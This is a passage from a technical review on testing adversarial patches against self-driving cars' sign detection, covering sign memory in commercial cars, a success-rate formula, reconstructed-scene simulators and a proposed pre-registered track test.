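To look for the cause, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks tried on the one car without it failed, and the car that two attacks fooled does have it.

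Wang and colleagues also worked out how memory should change the success rates that researchers measure on open models. Suppose a detector can see a sign from distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the system needs time $t$ to store a sign. The car then has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to store it. If researchers divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches and the attack's success rate in stretch $i$ is $f_i$, the predicted rates for the whole system are

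$$\text{hiding a sign}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{faking a sign}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

At 30 mph, with a storage time of half a second, an attack gets about 4.5 chances over 30 metres. An attack with an 80% success rate on each chance would hide a real sign on only 37% of approaches, because it must succeed every time, but would make a fake one appear on 99.9%, because it needs to succeed only once.

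When applied to detection rates from printed signs filmed outdoors, the formula lowered the average success rate for RP2 from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker knew the detector's weights. For SIB signs tested on models they were not designed for, it predicted success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking. Fake signs may therefore be the greater danger to cars with this kind of memory. However, the researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars, and the formula assumes that success at one moment doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

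A simulator could include this memory as an extra stage after the detector. That would remove one known difference between the simulator and commercial cars, but the cars' detectors would remain unknown.

### Simulators rebuilt from real recordings

If CARLA's artificial scenery is the problem, researchers can build the simulator from photographs of a real place. The usual method is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured 3D blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the photographs, and can then draw the scene from new positions. *Real2Sim* (2026) applies this method to driving recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. It models moving objects separately from the background so that a user can edit them. It draws about 28 frames per second, but it includes no attacks.

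*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the method to test adversarial patches. The software attaches a patch designed for one view to the object's surface in the reconstructed scene. It leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so any new error should come from the patch.

Unlike most simulator studies, this one included a direct physical check. The researchers reconstructed seven scenes containing objects such as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign and a laptop. They stuck the printed patch on the real object, took about 305 photographs per scene from different positions, and rendered the reconstruction from the same positions. They ran an image classifier on both sets. For comparison, they pasted the patch onto the rendered scene as a flat image with adjusted perspective. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

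| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat pasted patch | Reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
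| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Overall, the reconstruction's results were within one percentage point of the real-world results. It was especially accurate at close range and a steep angle, where the pasted patch seemed to work 60% of the time but the real patch almost never worked.

That overall agreement is partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 percentage points, while the pasted patch understated it by less. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, so they rely mainly on results from closer range. Longer distances matter for driving, though, because a car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 30 mph needs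 about 26 metres to stop.

Success rates can also be equal when the outcomes for individual images differ. If the attack worked in half of the photographs and only in the renderings that matched the other half, both rates would be 50% even though no pair had the same outcome. The images were already matched by position, so the researchers could have reported how many pairs had the same outcome.

They then tested patches on traffic signs in 28 scenes from Waymo recordings, rendering 2,457 views of each. The patches' success depended on the direction of approach, and the two detectors had different weak spots. Nobody attached real patches to those signs, and the signs were almost certainly more than 3 metres from the camera. The physical check also used a classifier instead of a detector, so it offers little support for the exact numbers in these scenes.

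The study covers mostly static scenes and leaves out changes in weather and light, motion blur and complete driving systems. In its comparison of attack designs, a penalty for unprintable colours made little difference. However, the penalty is meant to help after printing, and the comparison used only rendered patches, so it could not have shown the benefit.

### A track test with predictions made in advance

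A convincing check would compare driving outcomes, including cases where the simulator predicts that the attack will fail. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) set a precedent in ordinary safety testing. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, they built a digital copy of a Californian test track in the simulator that PASS later used. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

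The group then selected safe and unsafe simulated cases and repeated them on the track with a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the safe ones, 93.3% were safe on the track. There was no adversarial attack, but the same design would suit one:

1. Use a driving program that runs on both the simulated and the real car, and build a simulated copy of the track.
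2. Measure printed colour, camera processing and braking separately, and correct the simulator before making any predictions.
3. Run the full set of simulated conditions, with the attack, with no patch and with a random pattern. Define success as a driving error, such as crossing the stop line.
4. Draw at random, say, ten conditions where the attack succeeded and ten where it failed. Publish the list before the track test.
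5. Run each condition several times on a closed track, with the same controls, dummies in place of people and a safety driver. Log every stage of the software.
6. Report separately how often a simulated success failed on the track and how often a simulated failure succeeded there.

Suppose the 20 conditions gave these results:

| | Succeeded on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the simulator | 6 | 4 |
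| Failed in the simulator | 1 | 9 |

The simulator was right in 15 of 20 cases, but this overall figure doesn't show how often it missed attacks that work on real vehicles, which is the more serious error. If the full simulation had covered 1,000 conditions and produced 50 successes and 950 failures, the same proportions would mean that 30 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 were real successes. The simulator would have classified most of the dangerous conditions as safe.

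Ten cases are too few to estimate that rate well, because one surprise in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%. A group with limited track time should therefore spend more of it on simulated failures than on simulated successes. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call their worked example of reasoning from synthetic to real tests only a first step towards defensible safety claims.

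The group can use the logs from step 5 to find where a wrong prediction arose. If the real detector found a sign that the simulated one missed, the likely causes are rendering, printing or the camera. If both detectors missed it and only one car stopped, the tracker's timing or the brakes are more likely causes. The group can then correct the simulator, but it needs new track conditions to test the corrected version because it has already used the first 20 for tuning.
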